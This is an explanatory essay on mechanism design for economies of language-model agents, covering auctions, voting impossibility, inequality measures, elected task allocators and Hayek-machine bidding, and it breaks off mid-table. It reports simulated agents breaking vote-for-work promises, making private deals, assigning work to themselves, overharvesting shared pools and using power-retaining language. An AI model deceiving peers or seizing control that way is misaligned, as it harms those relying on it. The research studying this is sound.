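# Mechanism Design for Economies of AI Agents: Allocation Rules, Resource Limits and the Concentration of Control

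## Allocation rules, incentives and measures of concentration

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it. The designer knows what outcome would be good (for example, each job goes to whoever can do it best) but lacks some of the facts, and the people who hold those facts often gain by misreporting them. Economists built the theory for people and firms, and have applied it to auctions, taxation, regulation and voting. It also applies to populations of AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, either for themselves inside a simulation or on behalf of a person or organisation (the principal). Somebody has to write the rules by which these agents share processor time, paid work, money and votes.

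*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) sets up a situation with six agents and three paid tasks a day, so at least three agents go without work each day. The agents could enter a lottery for the tasks, bid for them in an auction, elect one of their number to assign them, or take equal turns, with three working one day and the other three the next. These rules differ in the reasons they give agents to cooperate or cheat, and in who controls the allocation.

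### Messages and outcomes

Leonid Hurwicz gave the general definition of a mechanism in 1960. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) summarizes it as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central office, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Each participant $i$ picks a message $m_i$ from a permitted set $M_i$, and a function $g$ maps the list $(m_1, \dots, m_n)$ to an outcome. The designer chooses the sets $M_i$ and the function $g$. The allocation rule is the part of $g$ that determines who receives the scarce resource, and another part may determine who pays what.

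The lottery and the equal turns need no messages because $g$ depends only on the dice or the calendar, so no agent can gain by lying. However, both rules are as likely to give a task to an agent that would botch it as to one that would finish it quickly. In the auction, the messages are bids, and $g$ picks the winners and their payments. The elected allocator rule has two rounds. The agents first cast six ballots, and then the winner alone sends a message that settles all three assignments.

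### Truthful bids

A mechanism is incentive-compatible, a term Hurwicz introduced in 1972, when participants can do no better than to report their true preferences. The standard example is the auction in William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose one task is for sale, and an agent that cannot see the other bids would gain 22 credits from doing it. The agent's profit for three possible bids, against three possible values of the highest rival bid, is as follows.

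| Agent's bid | Highest rival bid 15 | Highest rival bid 20 | Highest rival bid 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 (its true value) | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 2 | −4 |

In every column, the honest bid does at least as well as the alternatives. The agent's bid determines only whether it wins, because another bidder's bid sets the price. Bidding too low can therefore only lose the agent a profitable win, and bidding too high can only add wins at a loss.

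If winners paid their own bids instead, bidding their true values would leave them no profit, and each bidder would have to guess what its rivals will do. Vickrey solved a simple case in which the values of $N$ bidders are uniformly distributed over the same range starting at zero. In equilibrium each bids $(N-1)/N$ of its value, so six agents would each bid five sixths of what the task is worth to them. His argument for the second-price rule depends on bidders not colluding. If an agent with a value of 30 persuades the agent with 22 to stay out, and the next bid is 15, the price drops from 22 to 15 credits and the two can split the 7 credits saved.

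Second-price auctions are one case of a more general result, the revelation principle. If a mechanism can reach an outcome in equilibrium, so can one that asks participants to report their private information and makes honest reporting a best choice. A designer can therefore find out which outcomes are possible by considering only mechanisms of this second kind, since no other mechanism can reach an outcome that they cannot.

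The principle also implies that a lottery or a rota cannot be fully repaired by letting agents resell their tasks to whoever can use them better. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when buyer and seller each know only their own value, and either may refuse to deal, no mechanism makes every worthwhile trade happen. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best mechanism completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Only nine sixteenths of the worthwhile trades then take place, but the missing ones are the least valuable, so about 84% of the possible gain survives. The first allocation still matters because resale cannot recover the rest.

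The arguments above identify the best strategy, but in the evidence so far, how closely AI bidders follow it depends heavily on the model. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders and values between 0 and 49 dollars. All four language models in the main experiment bid too little on average, from 0.5 dollars below value (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 5.3 below (Gemma 3 27B), and some individual bids were off by 10 to 20 dollars. Human subjects tend to bid too much. The researchers then replaced the sealed bid with a rising clock, in which the price climbs in fixed steps, each bidder chooses only whether to stay or leave, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival quit. The rule for choosing the winner and setting the payment is the same as before, but the average shortfall shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars. With the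 clock, a bidder need not reason about hypothetical rival bids, because it can see at each step that staying is safe while the price is below its value.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately picked models that still make mistakes, and they report that more capable ones already bid close to their true values, so the finding is about weak bidders. It may still matter in practice, since anyone running thousands of agents has a reason to run cheap ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a much smaller test with a similar result. Under the same mechanism, one Llama model's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 trials and another's in only 1 of 30, although the outcome was efficient every time. With two small models, this is only an illustration. In an earlier run, the model that bid its true value appeared not to, because the software extracted the wrong number from its answers.

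### What voting cannot do

A second-price auction uses payments to make honest bidding a best strategy. Elections have no payments, and Allan Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved an impossibility result for them. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) gives the three definitions needed to state it. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can obtain a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. It is onto if every option wins under some set of ballots. It is a dictatorship if one voter's top choice always wins. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options using ranked ballots is a dictatorship if it is both strategyproof and onto.

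A small election shows the kind of lie that the theorem makes unavoidable. Six agents rank three work plans, and each ballot gives 2 points to the first plan, 1 to the second and 0 to the third (a Borda count). Three agents prefer them in the order A, B, C and the other three in the order B, A, C. If all six report truthfully, A and B both score 9, and A wins on an alphabetical tie-break. If one supporter of B instead reports B, C, A, plan A falls to 8 and B wins. Supporters of A can likewise rank B last, and if all six agents lie in this way, every plan scores 6, so C ties with the other two even though every agent likes it least.

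A designer can work around this in a few ways, each with a drawback. One is to offer only two options at a time, since a simple majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but whoever picks the options then holds much of the power. Another is to choose partly at random. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Gibbard later showed that a randomised rule that is strategyproof and never picks a result when everyone prefers another must be a lottery over dictators, which draws one ballot and follows it. If six agents use that rule to elect an allocator and each ranks itself first, the office goes to the agent whose ballot is drawn.

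A designer who accepts that manipulation is possible probably cannot count on it being rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, for three options and any rule that is far from a dictatorship and from excluding one of the options, even a random lie by a randomly chosen voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. Human voters seldom work through alternative ballots, but a software agent with a fair idea of how the others will vote can check all six rankings of three options almost instantly.

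### Measuring concentration

The usual summary of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which adds up the gaps between all pairs of holders and scales the sum by the average holding:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is what agent $i$ holds, $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ is the mean holding. Suppose six agents hold 6 credits between them, so the mean is 1 and the denominator is 72. If three agents hold 2 credits each and three hold nothing, 18 of the 36 ordered pairs differ by 2. The differences sum to 36 and $G$ is 0.5. If one agent holds all 6 credits, 10 ordered pairs differ by 6, the differences sum to 60 and $G$ is 0.83.

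That 0.83 is the maximum for six agents, because the Gini of $n$ agents cannot exceed $(n-1)/n$. With a thousand agents the maximum would be 0.999, so Ginis from populations of very different sizes are not directly comparable. The figure can also change greatly with the period measured and with whether agents that have dropped out are counted. Under equal turns, the Gini of task income is 0.5 on each day but 0 over every two days, if the tasks pay the same. If two survivors hold 3 credits each and four agents have gone broke, the Gini is 0.67 with all six counted and 0 with only the survivors. Zhang and Shang count all six, which seems right, because otherwise a rule could look fairer by bankrupting agents.

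Top share is a simpler measure. It is the fraction of the total held by the largest one, four or ten holders, and it picks up differences that the Gini misses. If one agent holds 4 of the 6 credits and the other five hold 0.4 each, the Gini is 0.5, the same as when three agents held 2 credits each, but the largest holder's share has risen from one third to two thirds. If credits carry votes, that agent now has a majority by itself.

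Describing concentration in real data usually requires both the Gini coefficient and the shares held by the top agents. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) studies a running contest among language-model agents, with readings from three days in October 2026. The Gini of the agents' scores was about 0.58. The top four agents held 49–50% of the total and the top ten held more than 92%, compared with 18% and 45% if the 22 seats in the study's baseline had equal shares. About ten agents therefore held nearly everything, though no single agent necessarily dominated. The Gini was 0.745 for the raw count of nodes, a more direct measure of activity. The study's explanation for the difference is that taxes and refunds even out the scores. That is plausible, but the 95% intervals (0.41 to 0.72 for scores, 0.57 to 0.84 for nodes) overlap so much that the difference could be noise.

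### Wealth and control

One can compute these figures for anything countable, and the choice of what to count probably matters more than the choice of formula. Control is the power to decide what others may do or receive, and it can be concentrated even when wealth is equal. Suppose the six agents elect an allocator who gives every agent, itself included, the same amount of equally paid work. After 60 days each agent has done 30 tasks and all hold the same wealth, for a Gini of 0. But the allocator has made all 180 assignments, and it could stop giving work to any of the others the next day. Counting assignments made instead of credits held gives a Gini of 0.83 and a top share of 100%.

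Conversely, an agent that grows rich through a long run of luck in a lottery has no control over other agents as long as credits buy neither tasks nor votes. Once credits do buy them, wealth brings control, but not always in proportion. If three agents hold 49, 49 and 2 credits and decisions need a majority of credits, any two of them can outvote the third, so the agent with 2 credits has as much voting power as either of the others.

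Zhang and Shang partly separate the two by computing one Gini coefficient for task assignments and another for energy, the currency of their simulation. However, task assignments show who receives work, not who assigned it. Measuring control requires a log of each decision and who made it.

Whoever chooses the allocation rule also has control. The Nobel Prize text warns that powerful parties will not necessarily select an efficient institution, and that the choice is likely to reflect the interests of whoever makes it. Before the six agents' first task came up, someone outside the group chose among a lottery, an auction, an election and taking turns.

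### Programs in place of people

The idea of governing software by such rules is much older than language models. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published three papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy and sell the use of a computer. One of these, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), proposes auctioning each slice of processor time by a variant of the second-price rule, so that a program only has to estimate what the slice is worth to it.

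They faced a problem that human auctions do not have. A program needs the processor to reconsider its bid, so one that has bid below the going price never runs and cannot raise its bid. To fix this, they placed bids on "escalators", which raise them automatically as the program waits. Programs paid rent for storage, and one that could not pay lost its place in memory.

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) lists ways in which programs differ from people. Some of these differences help the designer. For example, a computer system can make a rule physically binding, whereas human law can only punish those who break it. Other differences undercut assumptions on which the theory rests. Rules that give each participant one vote, one turn or one lottery ticket presuppose a stable count of participants, but *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that an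 artificial agent's competence can multiply by copying.

Many agents also run on the same model, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that prices stay informative despite errors by AI buyers if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Errors are less likely to be independent when the buyers share a model. Suppose six agents on one model all bid 5 credits below their values in a second-price auction. The agent with the highest value still wins, but it pays 5 credits too little, and the seller sees prices that look like collusion although the bidders never communicated. In an election, six ballots from one model may express little more than one opinion, even though they count as six votes.

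Budgets raise a different problem. A bankrupt person can still vote, but an agent in Zhang and Shang's simulation stops permanently when its energy reaches zero. Each allocation therefore determines who can bid and vote later, which a theory of one-off auctions leaves out. Vickrey's argument also depends on bidders being able to pay what they bid. An agent that values a task at 22 credits but has only 10 cannot pay a bid of 22, and one that will need credits for later charges may do better to save some.

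Finally, the theory describes participants who pursue consistent goals, and it is unclear how far language models do. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which models behaved like textbook maximisers of expected utility, alongside work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. They also warn that results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Auctions among people work tolerably well even though people are hardly consistent either. But the weaker models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid differently in the sealed and clock auctions, which a consistent maximiser would have had no reason to do, because the models' values and the rule for winning and paying were the same in both.

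## Elected agents that assign scarce work

An agent that wins an election may gain power over the others or only a title. Zhang and Shang designed their experiment, the previous section's example with six agents and three daily tasks, to separate the two. In some worlds (independent runs of the simulation, each with its own population), the winner decides who works. In others, the agents hold the same election, but a random draw decides who works.

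### The energy budget

Each world has six identical agents, running on a GPT or a DeepSeek model, and lasts 25 days. Every agent starts with 38 units of energy. It loses 3 units each day and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and gains energy for each task it solves. Agents can also transfer energy to one another.

The three daily tasks earn an agent 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, but only if the simulation verifies the answer. Talking and planning use little energy by comparison, since 37 model calls use about as much as one daily charge. An agent that earns nothing can cover 12 daily charges, so it runs out of energy and stops permanently on day 13, or sooner if it makes many calls. To last all 25 days, it must earn at least 37 units, which one 34-unit task nearly covers.

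If the agents solved every task, they would earn 70 units a day, far more than the 18 units their six daily charges add up to. But access to work would still be scarce.

Zhang and Shang also ran a version without productive tasks. The agents still talked and governed how resources were provided, but they made no substantive transfers to each other. Loans, gifts and bargaining over jobs appeared only when there was verified work to compete for.

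### An office with and without power

The main comparison has two conditions with six worlds each. In the Allocator condition, the election winner assigns the tasks and the simulation carries out the assignment. In the Figurehead condition, the agents vote through the same interface, but the simulation assigns tasks at random, so the winner's decisions don't change who gets work. Since both conditions include elections and leaders, the difference between them should show the effect of the power to assign tasks.

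| Measure | Allocator minus Figurehead |
|---|---|
| Differentiation, both models | +0.085 |
| Differentiation, GPT worlds | +0.122 |
| Differentiation, DeepSeek worlds | +0.047 |
| Gini of task assignments | +0.020 |
| Gini of energy | +0.149 |
| Officeholder's self-assignment | +0.29 |
| Days with tasks left unallocated | −2.67 |
| Longest exclusion of an agent from work | −1.5 days |

Differentiation, the main measure of inequality, rose by 0.085, which matches the average change in the two Gini coefficients. Almost nine tenths of that rise came from energy. Tasks were spread only slightly less evenly than under the random draw.

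This is surprising at first, because officeholders gave themselves work much more often than the draw gave it to them. One possible explanation is that several agents held the office in turn. If six agents served equal terms and each took a task on every day of its own term, their totals could still be equal. The Gini coefficient of task assignments would then not reflect the self-dealing.

The shorter exclusions are easier to explain. When a fair draw picks three of six agents each day, each agent has a 1 in 32 chance of missing any particular five days in a row, and over 25 days at least one of the six will probably have such a run. An officeholder can see who has been waiting and give that agent a turn, and may also do so because it wants that agent's vote.

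### Wording and stakes

Language models are trained on many texts about survival, leaders and elections, so the agents might have been imitating familiar stories. Zhang and Shang tested this with three variants of the Allocator condition, each run in four worlds and compared with four matched worlds. The first variant removed the survival wording from the prompts. The second replaced the loaded terms with neutral labels. The third made energy symbolic, so the simulation still counted it, but running out no longer limited what an agent could do.

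The wording barely affected the number of transfers between agents. There were 41 in the matched worlds, 46 without the survival language and 47 with neutral labels. Making energy symbolic cut the number to 1. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents' economic relations follow from the rules and what is at stake, which seems right for transfers as a whole.

It is less clear whether lending depended on the prompt's wording. A transfer counts as a loan if the agents describe it as a debt and reverse it within a day. GPT agents made an average of six loans per world in the matched worlds, but none under either change of wording. The wording could have caused this difference, but it could also be chance, because each group had only two GPT worlds and a single pair of agents that lent often could account for most of the original loans.

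Agents kept competing for task access when energy was symbolic and they no longer needed work to survive, and by some measures the competition intensified. Promises of task access rose from 9 to 36, with the whole increase in the DeepSeek worlds, and the average longest exclusion grew from 4 days to 7.75. Part of this increase may have occurred because agents that cannot run out of energy stay active to the end, so there are more candidates to make promises and more agents to exclude.

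### Votes in exchange for work

An elected official who controls jobs can offer them to voters in exchange for support. In one world, agent A5 offered A4 one of the three task slots and first pick of the task category in return for A4's support. A5 won the election, but in its next assignment it gave the tasks to A2, A6 and A1, leaving out both A4 and itself. A5 later told A4, "I made you a promise and I broke it", and admitted that A4 was the one it had cut.

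To find exchanges of votes for access to work, Zhang and Shang first searched the agents' messages for promises. This produced 169 candidates, but the search confused real commitments with requests and hypothetical remarks. They then linked all 3,954 official communications to the simulation's record of votes, assignments and energy. An exchange had to include a conditional request, the other agent's vote, the requester's victory and the promised assignment, in that order. A breach counted only if the agent who made the promise won, controlled the allocation, filled the slots and withheld the task even though the other agent had met every condition. Claims about vote-buying based only on chat logs probably overstate how often it happens.

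These bargains are weak because the voter delivers first. Once A4 has voted, it can only complain or vote differently next time. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that similar deals were also unreliable in a game where the elected agent has a different role. Five agents receive 20 tokens a round and choose how much to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. A manager sees each contribution and can spend tokens to punish or reward individual agents. In the standard version, the agents elect the manager every five rounds, and candidates can send voters private offers. Of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, the parties kept only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

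A designer could make candidates' promises of future work binding, since software can reserve a task slot until after the vote. This may not be an improvement, because a candidate who can reliably trade future jobs for votes needs the support of only a majority of voters and can leave everyone else without work.

### Testing the inference

Six worlds per condition is a small sample. The test of the main contrast gave p = 0.025, exactly the threshold Zhang and Shang had preregistered, so a slightly different outcome in one world could have changed whether it passed. The effect had the same sign for both models, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was more than twice as large for GPT as for DeepSeek, and each of those estimates uses only part of the sample.

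The energy Gini, which drives the result, also needs careful interpretation because it counts stopped agents as having zero energy. If $k$ of the six agents survive with equal energy, the Gini is $1 - k/6$, so each additional death raises it by 0.167. One extra death per world would therefore produce slightly more than the reported difference of 0.149, even if the survivors shared energy equally. The Gini also doesn't distinguish a world where the officeholder grew rich from one where an unlucky agent ran out of energy.

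In a typical world, some agents were bound to run out of energy whoever assigned the tasks, mainly because they failed at the work. Twelve worlds with three tasks a day for 25 days make at most 900 offers of work, and the agents solved 62 of them, which is about 7%, or roughly five per world. A world needs at least 222 units beyond the starting energy to keep all six agents running for 25 days. Even if every solution had earned the top rate of 34, the average world would have taken in only 176.

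The value of the office depended on how often agents solved the tasks it assigned. At a success rate of 7% and average pay of about 23 units, a task slot was worth roughly 1.6 units, or half a day's charge. The true figure is somewhat higher because the agents never attempted some of the 900 tasks. Still, each slot gave an agent only a small chance of a large payment, so much of the inequality in energy may reflect which agents happened to solve a task.

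The agents were also identical, so an allocator had little chance to match jobs to abilities, which is the usual argument for having one. The experiment also has no condition in which agents choose their own jobs. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a similar survival economy with no officeholder, where each agent picks its own job, loses energy if it fails and splits the pay with any others that solve the same job. An agent under that rule can avoid work that it expects to fail. Adding such a condition would show whether an elected allocator does better than having none, whereas the Figurehead condition shows only whether it does better than chance.

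### Inequality against wasted days

Zhang and Shang found that real authority produced more inequality but wasted fewer days, which looks like a trade-off. Both effects look smaller after the arithmetic above. The 2.67 days saved contain eight task slots, which yield about half a solved task at the observed success rate. That is worth 13 units for the whole world, or about two per agent. If agents solved every task, the same eight slots would be worth 187 units, and the case for an allocator would be much stronger.

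The Figurehead condition is also a rather weak baseline. Its worlds must have lost at least 2.67 days on average for the difference to be that large, yet a lottery that ran every day and drew only from living agents would lose none. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how the simulation handled random assignment. The shorter exclusions are a better argument for the officeholder, because even a perfectly reliable lottery produces long exclusions by chance, although a rota would avoid these too without giving anyone power.

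A similar pattern appears in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), where groups of 8 or 20 agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. Leaders could propose a harvesting policy but not enforce it, so their role was closer to Figurehead than to Allocator. Groups that held an election every cycle harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. They also harvested 16.7% more and survived about 35% longer than groups with a fixed leader. But on an equality index where 1 means equal harvests, elected groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest scored 0.79, compared with 0.97 for groups with a fixed leader instructed to care about the group.

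Elections alone do not explain that gap. The elected groups included four candidates instructed to have different temperaments, some of them selfish, and selfish agents took large harvests whether or not they held office. Groups of the same kind with no leader scored 0.76, slightly below the elected ones. Among 20 GPT-4.1 agents, leaderless groups scored higher than elected ones, 0.85 to 0.70. But each of those leaderless groups used up its resource in the first cycle, so differences between its members had little time to build up.

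Together, the two experiments suggest that an office can help a group without executable authority, at least when the problem is to agree on a policy. Whether executable authority adds enough to justify its risks probably depends on how much the allocator knows about the agents and the work, and neither experiment varied that.

### Term limits, rotation and a ban on self-assignment

In all the Allocator worlds, the election winner could assign work to itself and run again, so the data cannot show whether a differently designed office would keep the benefits with fewer drawbacks. No experiment on language-model agents appears to have tested a term limit or a ban on self-assignment for an agent that hands out work, though a few have tested something similar.

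Seyedin and colleagues compared a permanent manager, an elected one and a role that rotated to the next agent every round. Averaged over the six models they used, group members gained about 302 tokens each under a permanent manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 under rotation. These gaps are much smaller than the differences between models, where gains ranged from 209 to 340 tokens. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setting only five times and give no estimates of variance.

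Every agent in these groups ran on the same model, so rotation replaced one manager with a near copy of it. The comparison therefore does not establish that rotation is harmless, since it did not test what happens when a bad manager replaces a good one, or the reverse. The manager in this game also punishes and rewards agents after they have contributed, which is a different power from deciding who may work.

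The same study gives the best argument for term limits. In 27 elections among agents of one model, the group never replaced its manager. In 48 elections among mixed models, it did so four times, with Grok and Claude trading the role. Voters who opposed the incumbent split their votes among several challengers, and under plurality voting the incumbent needed only more votes than any one of them. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits on this basis but did not test them. A runoff between the top two candidates might also work, since it would address the split vote directly.

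Elected agents do not always become entrenched, though. Faulkner and colleagues had voters choose between written policies every cycle, and candidates with competitive temperaments often received no votes. Voters may find it easier to reject a bad leader when they judge announced policies than when they judge the incumbent's record, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in so many other ways.

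The closest evidence on self-assignment concerns a limit on what a powerful agent may take. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw from a pool that doubles after each round, up to a maximum. Three agents choose first, and the fourth sees their choices before making its own. The fourth agent is either a "boss", which may take at most 30 units per round like everyone else, or a "king", which may take whatever is left. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equal agents, and 72.7% lower with a king. With GPT-5, the pool survived in every run with a boss and in none with a king.

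Capping the powerful agent's own share seems to prevent a good deal of damage, at least for some models, but moving last was apparently still enough to cause some. Borah ran each model only five times per condition, and he appointed the boss and the king, so neither faced re-election. Greed also does more harm to a pool that can collapse than to a list of tasks that is renewed every morning.

In Zhang and Shang's economy, an allocator banned outright from assigning itself tasks would have no income and would stop after 12 days unless others supported it. A designer could keep terms short or pay the allocator a salary. But when Seyedin and colleagues paid managers 5 tokens a round, the number of models offering private deals rose from two of six to five. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round) and Claude's from 20 to 23.8, while GPT-4o made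 none with or without the salary. Deal-making fell when the role cost its holder tokens. An allocator could also get around a ban on self-assignment by giving the 34-unit task to an ally and receiving part of the pay as a transfer.

One way to avoid these incentives is to put the allocator outside the group. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model plays a mayor who assigns paid tasks to members with different abilities and costs. The benchmark scores the fairness of the members' earnings and the return on the money spent. The members receive the commissions, and the mayor faces no election in this task. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of judgement in assigning work, but it cannot show how a model behaves when its own income or re-election is at stake.

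Another option is to leave the office as it is and give its holder written principles. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small legislature and scored its speeches, bills and media reports for language about suppressing opponents, bypassing institutions or changing rules to keep power. The score fell from 1.85 under a minimal charter to 0.92 under a charter of explicit principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. There were few runs per setting. A larger problem is that the charter was in the officeholders' prompts, so the drop may partly show that models change how they talk when told to. An officeholder that talked about fairness could still give itself the best task unless the simulation rejected the assignment.

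## Auctions for the right to act

An auction can decide which agent acts next without giving any agent standing authority. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built groups of language-model agents that bid for the right to take each step of a task. The highest bidder acts, and no central program assigns turns. The agents' earnings determine which of them stay in the group, so the auction also affects who can bid on later tasks.

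The system of Qi and colleagues is a modern version of the Hayek machine, which *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tested on simulated problems about rearranging blocks. The machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices can coordinate people whose knowledge no central planner could collect. The Hayek machine's agents were simple rules of the form "in this condition, take this action", while the agents in the newer system are prompts for a language model.

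### The payment chain

Each agent has a trigger prompt, a policy prompt, a bid and a stock of money. At every step, the language model uses each agent's trigger prompt to read the state of the task and answer yes or no. Agents that get a yes enter the auction, the highest bid wins, and the winner's policy prompt produces the next action, such as a web search or a line of algebra. The system, not the agent, sets each bid once and then freezes it.

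The winner pays its bid to whichever agent acted before it. The first winner has no predecessor and pays the house, so its money leaves the economy. If an agent bids $b$, collects a reward $r$ from the task and receives $b_{\text{next}}$ from the next winner, its wealth changes by

$$\Delta W = r + b_{\text{next}} - b$$

Suppose three agents act in turn with bids of 2, 5 and 7, and only the last one collects the reward for the finished task. The agent that bids 7 doesn't win the first auction, because its trigger condition isn't met until the other two have acted.

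| Agent | Pays | Receives if the reward is 10 | Gain | Receives if the reward is 0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (bid 2) | 2 | 5 | +3 | 5 | +3 |
| Second (bid 5) | 5 | 7 | +2 | 7 | +2 |
| Third (bid 7) | 7 | 10 | +3 | 0 | −7 |

When the task succeeds, the agents gain a total of 8, the reward of 10 minus the 2 paid to the house. The first agent gains 3 even though it doesn't receive the reward, because the next agent paid 5 to take over the task in the state the first agent left it. Early contributors can therefore earn credit for a good result without anyone judging what each step was worth.

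When the task fails, the third agent loses 7 and the other two gain as much as before, even if the first agent's bad plan caused the failure. The chain corrects such errors slowly, so a bad plan may outlast several agents that tried to carry it out. If the third agent keeps failing, it runs out of money and the system removes it. The second agent then pays 5, finds no buyer and bears the loss itself. After the second agent goes bankrupt, the first bears the loss.

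The training procedure softens this a little. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, resets the survivors' wealth to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. Suppose the third agent starts with 20 units. It survives two failures, from which the first two agents keep 6 and 4 units. A third failure would take it below zero, so the system cancels the payments from that failure and the other agents gain nothing from it.

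Agents also pay rent at regular intervals, whether or not they have acted, so an agent whose trigger never fires eventually disappears. A rarely needed specialist has to earn enough each time it acts to cover its rent until it acts again. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later Hayek machine that instead taxed agents in proportion to the computing time they used, which probably made it easier for such specialists to survive. In that version, an agent could have children once its wealth passed 1,000. Economy of Minds periodically copies the richest agent's prompts with small changes, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. It also writes corrected versions of bankrupt or poor agents, which they call exploration.

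Wealth helps an agent in this economy survive and produce descendants, but it does not win the agent more turns, because each agent's bid stays fixed however rich it becomes. Qi and colleagues also tried three alternatives: bids in proportion to wealth (which would have turned money directly into control), one constant bid for everyone, and bids chosen by the language model. Fixing each agent's own bid worked best. They note that Baum had found adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles, in which agents overpay because they expect the next buyer to overpay too.

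Freezing the bids also makes this an unusual auction. Second-price auction theory predicts how a self-interested bidder will behave, but these agents have no bidding strategy and need not care about money. The system gets its results by removing agents that lose money and copying those that make it. Some other successors of the Hayek machine do use second-price auctions, according to *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

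### Newcomers and the value of a turn

Since incumbents cannot raise their bids, competition must come from new agents. When a newcomer's trigger first returns yes, the system sets its bid to the highest bid among the other agents in that auction plus a small random premium. The newcomer therefore wins its first auction and gets at least one trial.

Because the newcomer's own bid is frozen too, it keeps winning against the same competitors until it runs out of money or a later newcomer outbids it. The incumbents can't raise their frozen bids in response, and those that earn nothing in the meantime still owe rent, so a bad newcomer with plenty of starting money could bankrupt a good incumbent. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes a stricter test in the original Hayek machine, which admitted new agents only if their expected utility exceeded that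 of their direct competitors.

The newcomer rule limits how much an incumbent can earn from its position. Suppose a turn in some situation is worth 10 to the best specialist, and an incumbent of this quality holds it with a bid of 5, earning a profit of 5 each time. An equally good newcomer enters at 6, takes over the turn and earns a profit of 4. The next one enters at 7. This continues until the bid is within one premium of 10, when nearly all the profit goes to whoever acted before. A newcomer that enters at 6 when the turn is worth only 4 to it loses 2 each time and eventually goes bankrupt.

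Qi and colleagues prove a general version of this, their Theorem 1. For a situation $x$, let $V^*(x)$ be what the best eligible agent can expect to receive from acting, counting both the reward and the next winner's payment. Let $\beta_\infty(x)$ be the highest bid among agents that go on winning there forever without being removed, and let $\varepsilon_{\max}$ be the largest possible premium. Then, with probability 1,

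$$V^*(x) - \varepsilon_{\max} \le \beta_\infty(x) \le V^*(x)$$

The upper bound holds because an agent that on average pays more than it receives must eventually run out of money. For the lower bound, suppose the surviving bids stayed well below $V^*(x)$. Every near-optimal newcomer could then enter at a profit and would have some chance of lasting forever. With infinitely many such newcomers, at least one would succeed, and its bid would close the gap.

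The theorem assumes that the situation keeps recurring, that payoffs are bounded and do not drift over time, and that newcomers get their bids by the rule above. Its most demanding assumption is that a near-optimal specialist has a positive chance of entering whenever surviving bids are more than one premium too low. This assumes much of what one would want the economy to achieve, because the auction does not write prompts. If the language model never writes a good prompt for some situation, bankruptcy can only select among poor ones.

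Stable payoffs are also a strong assumption while the population is changing, because each agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid. In the example, the second agent's turn is worth 7 only as long as the third agent survives. The theorem also describes what happens after infinitely many auctions, whereas the training runs lasted 100 tasks in mathematics and 30 in finance. It gives a reason the mechanism might work, but evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

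### Results in mathematics and finance

MATH is a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Qi and colleagues started with planners, executors and verifiers, and allowed each agent only 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, too few to solve a whole problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0% after it. A complete agent, meaning a single agent on the same model without those limits, scored 51.9%. With Gemma-2-9B, the group's accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against 44.3% for the complete agent.

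The finance benchmark asks questions about company filings. Each agent had only one of four tools, and accuracy rose from 45% to 60%. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%. Single-tool agents that debated scored 50%, as did agents with all four tools that improved by sharing experience.

The researchers also ran the economy with altered settings or with parts removed.

| Setting | Mean accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
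|---|---|---|
| MATH, complete agent | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| MATH, full economy | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| MATH, rent × 10 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
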